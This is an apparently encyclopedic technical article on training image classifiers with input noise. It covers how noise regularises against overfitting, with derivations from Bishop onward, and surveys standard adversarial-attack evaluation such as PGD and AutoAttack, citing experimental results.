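# Training neural networks with input noise and distortions: effects on overfitting and on adversarial misclassification

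## Overfitting, noise and adversarial examples: the background

In training with input noise, the training program randomly alters each example before the neural network processes it, for instance by adding a little noise to every pixel of a photograph, but keeps the label the same. Practitioners use this technique to help a network do better on examples outside its training set and keep working when images are grainy, blurred or crooked. In 2013, researchers showed that very small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an accurate network misclassify it. This added to interest in the technique because a network trained to tolerate random changes might also tolerate chosen ones, though the technique gives only limited protection against them.

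### Image classifiers and their training

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object turns these numbers into 1,000 scores and predicts the class with the highest score.

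The function depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training sets the weights by lowering a loss, a measure of how wrong the network is on examples with known labels. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch of images. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

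The research repeatedly uses a few public image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers). CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers), and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The standard version of ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Overfitting and regularisation

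A network overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that accuracy on new examples suffers. The usual symptom is higher accuracy on the training set than on a test set not used in training. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images.

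Measures meant to narrow the gap are called regularisation. One of them, weight decay, penalises large weights. On its own, it raised this network's test accuracy only to 86.03%. Showing the network randomly cropped versions of the training images raised it to 89.31%, closing about a quarter of the gap. Random cropping is a simple form of data augmentation, in which the training program makes altered copies of the examples it already has. Noise training is another form.

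In the same study, Zhang and colleagues replaced all the training labels with random ones, and the network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. A network of this size can therefore memorise its whole training set, so a perfect training score is not evidence that it has learned anything useful for classifying new images. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation often helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good test accuracy.

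Ten years later, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, still call it a central puzzle why networks generalise at all. They trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they grew more confident while disagreeing more with one another. No complete theory therefore predicts how much a given alteration will help in noise training, so the case for it has to rest mostly on experiments.

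### One training step with noise

With Gaussian noise, the most common kind, a training step on the 224 by 224 photograph goes as follows.

1. Take the photograph and its label, say "panda".
2. Draw 150,528 fresh random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma).
3. Add one of them to each pixel value.
4. Clip the result to the valid range: anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
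5. Keep the label "panda", compute the loss on the noisy photograph, and update the weights to lower it.

With σ = 0.1, noise might change a pixel value of 0.50 to 0.57. If the noise adds 0.09 to a value of 0.96, the result is 1.05, which is then clipped to 1. The same photograph gets different noise in each epoch, so the network almost never receives the same input twice.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, write the aim as a single formula. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

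E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_δ [ L( f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y ) ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here x is the image, y its label, δ the noise, f_θ the network and L the cross-entropy loss. The two E's are averages, one over the training images and one over the noise. The network should have a low average loss on noisy versions of each image, not only on the image itself.

Training recipes differ in how much noise they add. Rusak and colleagues add it to half of each batch and leave the other half clean to preserve accuracy on clean images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, draw σ at random between 0 and a chosen maximum. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, add noise only in occasional whole epochs, with clean epochs in between.

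Other random alterations can take the place of Gaussian noise in the same procedure:

- Impulse noise replaces randomly chosen values with black or white. In the version that Wiemann and colleagues use, each number in the image has a fixed chance of being hit, and a number that is hit becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, so nothing of its old value survives.
- Shifts, rotations and elastic warps move the content of the image about. An elastic warp stretches some small regions and squeezes others.
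- Lens blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The grid of weights, or kernel, depends on the lens fault. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) takes its kernels from optics, with shapes that vary and differ by colour, and applies a randomly selected one to each training image in each epoch.
- Lens bending turns straight lines into curves. *Computer Stereo Vision for Autonomous Driving* (2020) distinguishes barrel distortion, where magnification falls away from the centre and lines bow outwards, pincushion distortion, where lines bow inwards, and a mixture called mustache distortion. *DarSwin* (2023), a paper on networks for wide-angle lenses, warps ImageNet photographs in this way during training, with the strength of the warp drawn at random.

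Training on altered inputs assumes that the original label is still correct after the alteration. This assumption is safe for mild noise but can fail for strong alterations. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image deliberately and slightly altered so that a network misclassifies it. They searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

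"Smallest" requires a measure of distance, and two are standard. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. If an image had only four values and an alteration changed them by 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0, the L2 distance would be √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the L-infinity distance would be 0.04.

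In large images, the L-infinity and L2 distances for the same change can differ greatly. If an attacker moves each of the 150,528 values in the photograph by 8/255, a common limit in this research, the L-infinity distance is about 0.03 and the L2 distance about 12. Gaussian noise has a typical L2 length of σ√n, where n is the number of values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 39. Its L-infinity distance would be around 0.45 before clipping, because a few of so many random draws are extreme. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel can also produce a large L2 distance if the picture has many sharp edges, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift. Neither measure closely matches what people see, and robustness in one does not automatically imply robustness in the other.

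Crafted changes to an image cause far more misclassification than random changes of similar size. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to 0% with crafted changes that had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole pixel range, made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

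The crafted changes also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors on 20.3% of images in a network with two hidden layers of 100, while somewhat larger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused none. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, points out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, which is evidence against depth being the cause. The problem persists, according to the title of a more recent paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

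### How an attack works

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. The US standards institute (NIST (2025)) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and look at the outputs, which may be scores or only the predicted label. Recent black-box methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute network, attack it with full access, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. White-box attacks assume a great deal of knowledge, but they are the right test for a defence, because one that works only while the attacker is ignorant may fail as soon as details leak.

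Most white-box attacks on images use the gradient, in a mirror image of training. Training holds the image fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss; the attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, by moving every pixel value up or down by the full permitted amount ε (epsilon). The standard multi-step version is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick. For an L-infinity limit ε it runs like this:

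1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds.

Accuracy under attack depends a good deal on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Both attacks had the same limit of 8/255. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the attack and its limit are reported with it.

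PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to real robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute such failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, let PGD find far more errors.

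Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the network up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients, so it can succeed where misleading gradients make the other attacks fail. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and obtained lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, with a drop of more than 10% for 13 models. Older claims of robustness that rest on a single weak attack, including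 claims about noise training, therefore deserve some suspicion.

### Three kinds of accuracy

A noise-trained network can do well or badly in three separate respects, and results for one often get quoted as if they settled another.

| Kind of accuracy | What alters the test images | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| On clean new images | Nothing | Share classified correctly |
| On degraded images | A process that takes no account of the network | Share classified correctly, averaged over the degradations |
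| Under attack (robust accuracy) | An attacker searching within a stated distance | Share for which the attack finds no error |

Overfitting shows up in accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on degraded images is an average, so rare failures hardly affect it. Robust accuracy measures the worst case. Ford and colleagues define it as the probability that an image lies further than ε from the nearest input that the network gets wrong. Nobody can compute that distance exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate robust accuracy from the errors that an attack finds, and true robust accuracy may be lower than the estimate.

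Which of these matters most depends on the use. Rusak and colleagues argue that ordinary corruptions are often the greater concern in practice, since a self-driving car will encounter hail and faulty sensor pixels whether or not anyone attacks it. Corruptions and attacks are also harder to separate outside the laboratory. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the attackers cropped, masked or blurred their images without using any optimisation.

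ImageNet-C is the standard test for degraded images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The summary score, mean corruption error, divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the 15 ratios as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scored 76.7. On clean images it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost much of its relative advantage when the images were degraded.

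Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the test to measure how networks perform on corruptions absent from their training, and they discourage training on the 15 types in the test. Gaussian noise is one of these types, so a network trained with it has in effect seen part of the test. For this reason, Rusak and colleagues also report results without the noise corruptions.

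## How input noise penalises sensitivity to the input

When the noise is small, the average loss over noisy copies of an example is approximately the loss on the clean example plus a penalty on how steeply the network's output changes with its input. Bishop (1995) gave the standard derivation in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Tikhonov regularisation penalises the squared derivatives of a fitted function, so training favours smooth functions.

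If the output of a network with one input has slope s at some point, input noise with standard deviation σ makes the output vary with a standard deviation of about σs. When the output without noise is correct, this variation adds about σ²s² to the mean squared error. A function that bends sharply to pass through every training example is steep in many places, so its loss under noise is high.

### Bishop's derivation

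Bishop's derivation takes three steps and starts from the squared error ½(y − t)², where y is the network's output for the input x and t is the target, for example 1 for "panda" and 0 for anything else. If the network has several outputs, the total error is the sum of their errors. The noise ξ has one component ξᵢ for each input value.

1. Expand the output in powers of the noise. With yᵢ for the slope of the output in input i, and yᵢⱼ for its second derivatives:

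   y(x + ξ) ≈ y + Σᵢ ξᵢyᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼyᵢⱼ

2. Subtract the target, square, and keep everything with at most two factors of noise. With r = y − t for the residual, the loss on the noisy input is

   ½r² + r Σᵢ ξᵢyᵢ + ½(Σᵢ ξᵢyᵢ)² + ½r Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼyᵢⱼ

3. Average over the noise. Each ξᵢ has mean zero, so the part with a single factor of noise disappears. The product ξᵢξⱼ averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise, because the components are independent. This leaves

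   average loss ≈ ½r² + (σ²/2) [ Σᵢ yᵢ² + r Σᵢ yᵢᵢ ]

The bracket contains the squared slope of the output plus the residual times the output's curvature. Bishop's paper has an extra factor of ½ on the curvature part. A simple case shows that this is a slip. If y = x² and t = 0, the loss on the noisy input is ½(x + ξ)⁴, and the part of its average proportional to σ² is 3x²σ². The formula above gives ½σ²(4x² + 2x²), which is also 3x²σ². With the extra ½ it would give 2.5x²σ². A later report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995), omits the factor, but *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) includes it. The slip doesn't affect Bishop's result, because the curvature part drops out.

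### Why the curvature part drops out

Unlike the squared slope, the residual times the curvature can be negative. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adding noise to the input of a model* that if a network's outputs are too high or too low on average, this term can reward very large curvature, which makes the network's function less smooth.

Bishop's argument for dropping it concerns the best possible function. The function with the lowest clean squared error gives, at each input, the average of the targets that occur there. Small noise moves the best function away from this average only by an amount proportional to σ². At the best function, the average residual is therefore also of order σ². The curvature part already carries a factor of σ², so its contribution is of order σ⁴, which is negligible for small noise. What remains is

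average loss ≈ ½r² + (σ²/2) Σᵢ yᵢ²

The individual residuals don't have to be small for this. If 70% of the examples at some input have target 1 and 30% have target 0, the best output is 0.7. The residuals are then −0.3 and 0.7, and they average to zero across the examples.

The argument assumes that the noise is small enough for the expansion to hold and that there is enough data to average over many targets at each input. It also assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the average target and that training finds it.

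Image collections rarely meet the requirement of ample data, since each photograph usually occurs once with one label. For this situation, Jacobsen and colleagues consider a network that fits all its training targets. Its residual is zero at every training example, so the curvature part vanishes there too. Among the many functions that fit the same targets, training with noise then favours the one with the smallest squared slope. Large classifiers that memorise their training sets, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, come close to fitting every target in this way.

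Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that the penalty applies only at the training examples, whereas textbook regularisation usually penalises the slope everywhere. The effect can still be strong. They deliberately overtrained a network with 671 weights on 31 points in the plane, and it learned a contorted boundary between the two classes. When they trained the same network from the same starting weights for the same time with Gaussian input noise of σ = 0.1, it learned a much smoother boundary.

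The noisy error and the slope-penalised error can have different minima even when the noise is small, because a term that is negligible in size at the minimum can still shift it. Bishop's conclusion that the minima are the same is therefore slightly too strong. Suppose the true relation is t = x² and the inputs are spread evenly along a line. The best response to a noisy input z is the average of x² given z, which is z² + σ². Minimising the slope-penalised error instead gives z² + 2σ², which is twice as far above the true curve. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (G. An, 1996) likewise describes the penalties from input noise as related to but distinct from those of ordinary regularisation.

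### The linear case: ridge regression

For a linear model y = wx the curvature is zero and the slope is w everywhere. The expansion then has no higher terms to neglect, so the result is exact for noise of any size. Without the factor of ½, the average squared error is

w²·mean(x²) − 2w·mean(xt) + mean(t²) + σ²w²

Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, adds such a multiple of w² to the squared error. The penalised error is smallest at w = mean(xt) / (mean(x²) + σ²). If both means equal 1, training without noise gives w = 1, and training with noise of standard deviation 0.5 gives w = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

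The smaller weight is a compromise between fitting the clean data and reducing the effect of noise. At w = 1, noise adds 0.25 to the error. At w = 0.8, noise adds only 0.16 and the poorer fit to the clean data adds 0.04, for a total of 0.20.

In neural-network terms, this is weight decay. Bishop's later report notes that, unlike standard weight decay, the penalty does not apply to the model's constant offset. The offset is exempt because it does not amplify noise. In a network with several layers, the slope depends on how the layers combine, so penalising it is not the same as shrinking every weight.

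### Cross-entropy and the "curvature penalty"

The same expansion works for cross-entropy, or for any other smooth loss ℓ applied to a score z:

average loss ≈ ℓ + (σ²/2) [ ℓ″ · Σᵢ zᵢ² + ℓ′ · Σᵢ zᵢᵢ ]

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the score. For squared error, ℓ″ is 1 and ℓ′ is the residual, which gives Bishop's formula. Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, prove a more general version, which covers multiple scores and noise stronger in some directions than in others. They needed it because they trained a decoder of brain recordings on realistic disturbances, such as the electrical traces of eye movements and heartbeats. The penalty falls mainly on sensitivity to those disturbances. Similarly, noise confined to the directions in which an image can move penalises only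 the slope along those directions.

More recently, Wiemann and colleagues wrote the effect of Gaussian noise as σ²/2 times the summed curvature of the loss with respect to the input, which they call a curvature penalty, in contrast to a gradient penalty. Bishop's general formula has a squared slope in place of this curvature. Both are correct, because the curvature of the loss contains the squared slope of the output. In the linear model, for example, the output wx has no curvature in x, but the loss ½(wx − t)² has curvature w², which is the squared slope of the output.

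For a classifier with two classes, cross-entropy and a predicted probability p, the slope part becomes

(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · Σᵢ zᵢ²

Bishop's paper writes the same quantity in terms of pᵢ, the slope of p itself with respect to input i, as (σ²/2) · Σᵢ pᵢ² / (p(1 − p)). With many classes, Ballyk and colleagues' formula amounts to computing the variance of the scores' slopes for each input value, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and summing these variances. If a change in one pixel raises every score equally, the probabilities stay the same and that pixel adds nothing to the penalty.

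The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5, 0.09 when p = 0.9 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so the penalty nearly disappears for examples that the network classifies confidently.

According to Ballyk and colleagues, the curvature part of the penalty vanishes if the scores are locally linear in the input or if the predictions nearly match the labels. But if the correct class has probability p, the curvature part has a factor of 1 − p and the slope part has a factor of p(1 − p). Both shrink at the same rate as p approaches 1, so confident predictions alone do not make the curvature part small relative to the slope part. Bishop's averaging argument avoids this difficulty only where the classes overlap, so that the best p stays between 0 and 1. For modern networks, local linearity is a safer reason to drop the curvature part, because many of them consist of units that output either zero or their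 input, which makes the scores linear within each of many regions of the input space.

### Impulse noise has a mean

The derivation so far assumes that the noise averages to zero, which is not true of impulse noise. If each value xᵢ has a chance q of being replaced by 0 or 1 with equal probability, its average change is q(½ − xᵢ). On average, black values become lighter, white values become darker, and mid-grey values stay the same. The average of all the corrupted copies of a photograph is therefore the same photograph with its contrast reduced by the fraction q.

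Wiemann and colleagues expand the loss L in this change and obtain

average loss ≈ L + q Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ) Lᵢ + (q/2) Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²) Lᵢᵢ

where Lᵢ and Lᵢᵢ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value. They interpret the part with Lᵢ as a penalty on the size of the gradient. In support, they use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that it cannot exceed q times the length of the vector ½ − x times the length of the gradient.

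The first-order part can be positive or negative, so having an upper bound does not make it a penalty. For a single white pixel (x = 1) with L₁ = −2, it is q · (−½) · (−2) = +q, and training is pushed to reduce it. With L₁ = +2, it is −q, and training is pushed to make the gradient even larger. The gradient has the same size in both cases, and so does the bound. The first-order part measures how fast the loss rises or falls as the contrast fades, so lowering it trains the network to handle lower contrast. On examples that the network already fits almost perfectly, the gradient of the loss is close to zero and this part has little effect.

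Impulse noise penalises steepness by the same mechanism as Gaussian noise. Its fluctuations around the faded image average to zero, so they affect the average loss through its curvature, which contains the squared slope of the output. The squared slope with respect to pixel i is weighted by ½ − xᵢ + xᵢ², which is ½ for black and white pixels and ¼ for mid-grey ones. This supports Wiemann and colleagues' observation that impulse noise acts most strongly on high-contrast features.

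The expansion is also less reliable for impulse noise. It omits products of changes to different pixels because these are proportional to q² rather than q. This is reasonable for small q, but Wiemann and colleagues use values up to 0.65. They state in a footnote that the omitted products vanish on average for large enough batches, but the average for pixels i and j is q²(½ − xᵢ)(½ − xⱼ), which is generally not zero. At q = 0.65, each omitted product has about a third of the weight of a retained squared change if the pixels are black or white, and a CIFAR-sized image has 3,071 omitted products for every squared change. Replacing a black value with white is also a large change, even when it happens rarely. The formula is best taken as a qualitative guide, and the case for impulse noise has to rest on experimental results.

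### Noise combined with an explicit penalty

If noise amounts to a slope penalty, a training program could compute the penalty directly and leave out the noise. Bishop recommended this in a later report, partly because the training methods he considered needed many noisy copies of the whole data set. That reason is weaker for methods that train on small batches and draw fresh noise each time.

Rifai and colleagues combined the two. They evaluated an explicit slope penalty at a noisy input, adding λ Σᵢ yᵢ(x + ξ)² to the loss on the clean input. Averaged over the noise, the added term is

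λ Σᵢ yᵢ² + λσ² Σᵢⱼ yᵢⱼ² + a product of slopes and third derivatives

The second sum penalises squared curvature, which is never negative. Adding noise to the input of an ordinary loss produces such a penalty only at order σ⁴, whereas the combination produces it at order σ². With σ = 0.1, σ² is 0.01 and σ⁴ is 0.0001, so the combination can penalise curvature much more strongly. Rifai and colleagues print some incorrect coefficients (2λσ² instead of λσ², for instance), but these errors do not affect the difference in order. The product of slopes and third derivatives can have either sign, so the method does not remove every unwanted term.

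They tested the idea on MNIST, on a version of MNIST with only black and white pixels, and on USPS, a smaller collection of handwritten digits. The figures are error rates on test images.

| Training method | MNIST | Black-and-white MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Weight decay | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
| Slope penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
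| Noise and slope penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.6% |

Noise and the explicit penalty give almost the same error on all three datasets, as Bishop's result would suggest, and both do clearly better than weight decay. Combining noise with the penalty reduces the error only slightly further. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the drop from 1.31% to 1.19% amounts to 12 images, and Rifai and colleagues don't report how much the error varies between training runs. Their best results came from noise with σ = 0.1.

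### Examples as small clouds

Noise training can also be interpreted without assuming that the noise is small. Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the training points. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replace each point with a cloud of probability around it, which represents unseen examples that probably lie nearby and have the same label. They call the average loss over these clouds the vicinal risk. When the clouds are Gaussian, noise training minimises exactly this risk, and for a linear model with squared error the result is ridge regression.

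Chapelle and colleagues show that smearing the data in this way is equivalent to smearing the loss function. For a linear classifier that counts mistakes, each example then contributes the share of its cloud that falls on the wrong side of the boundary. With σ = 0.1, that share is about 2% for an example 0.2 from the boundary and about 31% for one 0.05 away, so examples close to the boundary count most. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, then as σ shrinks towards zero, the loss depends almost entirely on the nearest examples. The best boundary is then the one as far as possible from them, which is the boundary that a support vector machine, a widely used classifier, finds. With σ exactly zero, any boundary that separates the training examples does equally well.

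The experiments used a loss function that included the clouds, instead of drawing random noise. The task was to distinguish handwritten 1s from other digits with a linear classifier trained on 250 examples of each. A support vector machine with the widest possible margin had an error rate of 3.34%. Clouds of a fixed size reduced this to 2.79%, and clouds whose size depended on the spacing of the examples reduced it to 2.54%.

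The cloud view also describes what a very flexible network learns from limited data. Koistinen and Holmstrom (1991), in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, show that such a network approaches kernel regression, whose output is a weighted average of all the training targets:

y(x) = Σₙ k(x − xₙ) tₙ / Σₙ k(x − xₙ)

The weight k is the density of the noise, so nearby training examples count more than distant ones. With very little Gaussian noise, the output is close to the target of the nearest training example, and with a lot of noise it approaches the average of all the targets.

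Koistinen and Holmstrom tried this on an artificial problem with two overlapping classes in four dimensions, where the lowest possible error rate was 11.6%. They trained a network with 44 weights on 44 examples. Its error rate was 28.1% without noise and 18.9% with ten noisy copies of each example, while kernel regression reached 20.1%. With 176 examples, these error rates fell to 21.0%, 14.5% and 16.4%. In the smallest experiment, a statistical criterion set the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.8 for one class and 1.6 for the other, compared with 1 and 2 for the classes themselves. This noise reduced the error rate considerably, even though it was far too large for Bishop's expansion to apply.

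### Where the small-noise formula fails

Whether noise counts as "small" depends on the network as well as on σ. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, found the exact effect of Gaussian noise of any size for a network with one hidden layer, a linear output, and hidden units whose S-shaped response is the cumulative bell curve. Averaging such a unit's response over the noise leaves its shape unchanged and divides the unit's weights w and threshold by √(1 + σ²‖w‖²), where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

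A small-noise approximation would multiply the weights by 1 − σ²‖w‖²/2 instead. With σ = 0.1 and a weight vector of length 2, the exact factor is 0.981 and the approximate one 0.980. With a length of 20, the exact factor is 0.447 and the approximate one is −1, which would invert the unit's response. The noise is the same in both cases, but it counts as small only if the unit responds almost linearly over the range that the noise covers. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, come to a similar conclusion for networks in general. They treat averaging over Gaussian noise like the spreading of heat and show that the quality of the small-noise approximation depends on how smooth the network is overall, not only at the training examples.

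A recent experiment illustrates where the small-noise explanation fails. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning*, fine-tuned an image generator to detect faults such as air bubbles and folds on microscope slides. During fine-tuning, they put Gaussian noise into the input that normally carries a description of the image. This raised the separation between the scores of faulty and clean areas from 1.34 standard deviations to between 1.71 and 1.82. They then varied the noise's standard deviation by a factor of eight, with a fixed noise sample for each image area. By the small-noise formula, the penalty should have grown 64-fold, but the separation changed by less than it did between training runs with different random seeds. They take this as the limit of the small-noise explanation.

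In *Learning from almost nothing*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on images in which each pixel had a chance p of being replaced by a random grey value. At p = 0.75, a person can hardly recognise the training images, but the networks still classified around 80% to 90% of clean MNIST test digits correctly.

To explain this, Tahmassebpur and colleagues analysed infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. As the noise increases, the training examples become statistically almost interchangeable. The main remaining difference is between the class averages, because averaging many examples cancels most of their noise. To a first approximation, the network assigns each test image to the class whose average training image it most resembles. This rule holds for any depth and for many kinds of unit and noise. With slight noise, a flexible network can keep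 a detailed but smoother boundary, whereas extreme noise leaves little more than a comparison with one template per class.

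## How much noise, of what kind and when: effects on overfitting

Noise makes a network's function smoother, but this helps with clean new inputs only if the smoother function is more accurate. In small networks with few training examples, noise often lowers the error rate considerably. In the most thorough recent test on modern image classifiers, moderate noise lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, and heavy noise in every epoch raised it sharply.

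### Early experiments with small samples

In 1991, Sietsma and Dow reported that adding noise to training data could reduce a network's errors on new examples. *Noise-injected neural networks show promise for use on small-sample expression data*, a study of gene-expression measurements, traces later research on the method to this result.

Koistinen and Holmstrom, whose classification experiment also showed large gains, fitted a network with 40 weights to noisy points on a sine curve. Here they added noise to the targets as well as the inputs. With 40 points, noise training roughly halved the mean squared distance from the true curve, from 0.0218 to 0.0104. With 80 points, it cut the distance by about a third, from 0.0076 to 0.0053. They acknowledge that they picked favourable conditions and warn that the amount of noise "cannot be selected blindly". In their classification experiment, the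 statistical criterion used to set the amount of noise gave about a sixth less with 176 examples than with 44, because examples that lie closer together leave smaller gaps for the noise to fill.

Mitani, Hamamoto and Tomita (1996), in *Evaluation of the Noise Injection in High Dimensions*, tested noise on artificial data with 8 to 32 measurements per example and mostly 32 training examples per class. They repeated each experiment 100 times with fresh data. Noise reduced the average error in almost all settings, and they recommend a variance of 1 or less. Noise helped most clearly when the two classes overlapped little, likely because a noisy copy of an example then rarely falls where the other class is more common, so its label stays correct.

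### One noisy epoch after every five clean ones

Wiemann and colleagues tested interleaved noise on three networks. They trained a WideResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, and fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet50 for 50 epochs and a vision transformer (ViT) for 30. WideResNet and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A ViT cuts the image into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and relates every patch to every other.

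The schedule has five clean epochs followed by one in which every training image receives noise. (The paper also lists 20 noisy epochs in a run of 100, which would be every fifth epoch.) The switch to noise can destabilise training. Once a network has nearly fitted the clean images, their gradients are small, and a sudden noisy epoch produces much larger ones. Wiemann and colleagues therefore multiply each noisy update by

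f × (size of the clean gradient) / (size of the noisy gradient)

where the clean gradient's size is its average over the last clean epoch. They set f to 0.4, so a noisy step is 40% as large as a typical clean one at the same learning rate. The method needs no extra epochs and almost no extra computation.

These are the average error rates over five random seeds:

| Network and data | Noise in training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
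|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | None | 25.7% | 52.6% |
| | Gaussian | 24.9% | 47.5% |
| | Impulse | 24.8% | 49.3% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | None | 25.8% | 89.1% |
| | Gaussian | 25.5% | 88.2% |
| | Impulse | 25.1% | 87.3% |
| ViT, ImageNet | None | 20.1% | 69.5% |
| | Gaussian | 19.5% | 66.1% |
| | Impulse | 20.0% | 67.7% |

Wiemann and colleagues call the last column mean corruption error, but it is a plain average over the 15 corruptions, without the division by AlexNet's errors.

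The clean gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 the standard errors are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so a gain of 0.8 or 0.9 is a little under twice its own standard error. The result is more convincing because it was repeated. Wiemann and colleagues also added noise to four other training methods on each network, and every time at least one of the two kinds lowered the clean error. But choosing the better kind after seeing the results overstates the benefit. In 4 of the 30 combinations of network, method and noise, the clean error rose, by up to 0.4 points.

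The gains on corrupted CIFAR-100 images are well beyond chance. Even without the noise corruptions in the test, training with Gaussian noise still lowered the error from 47.1% to 43.2%, and training with impulse noise lowered it to 43.8%.

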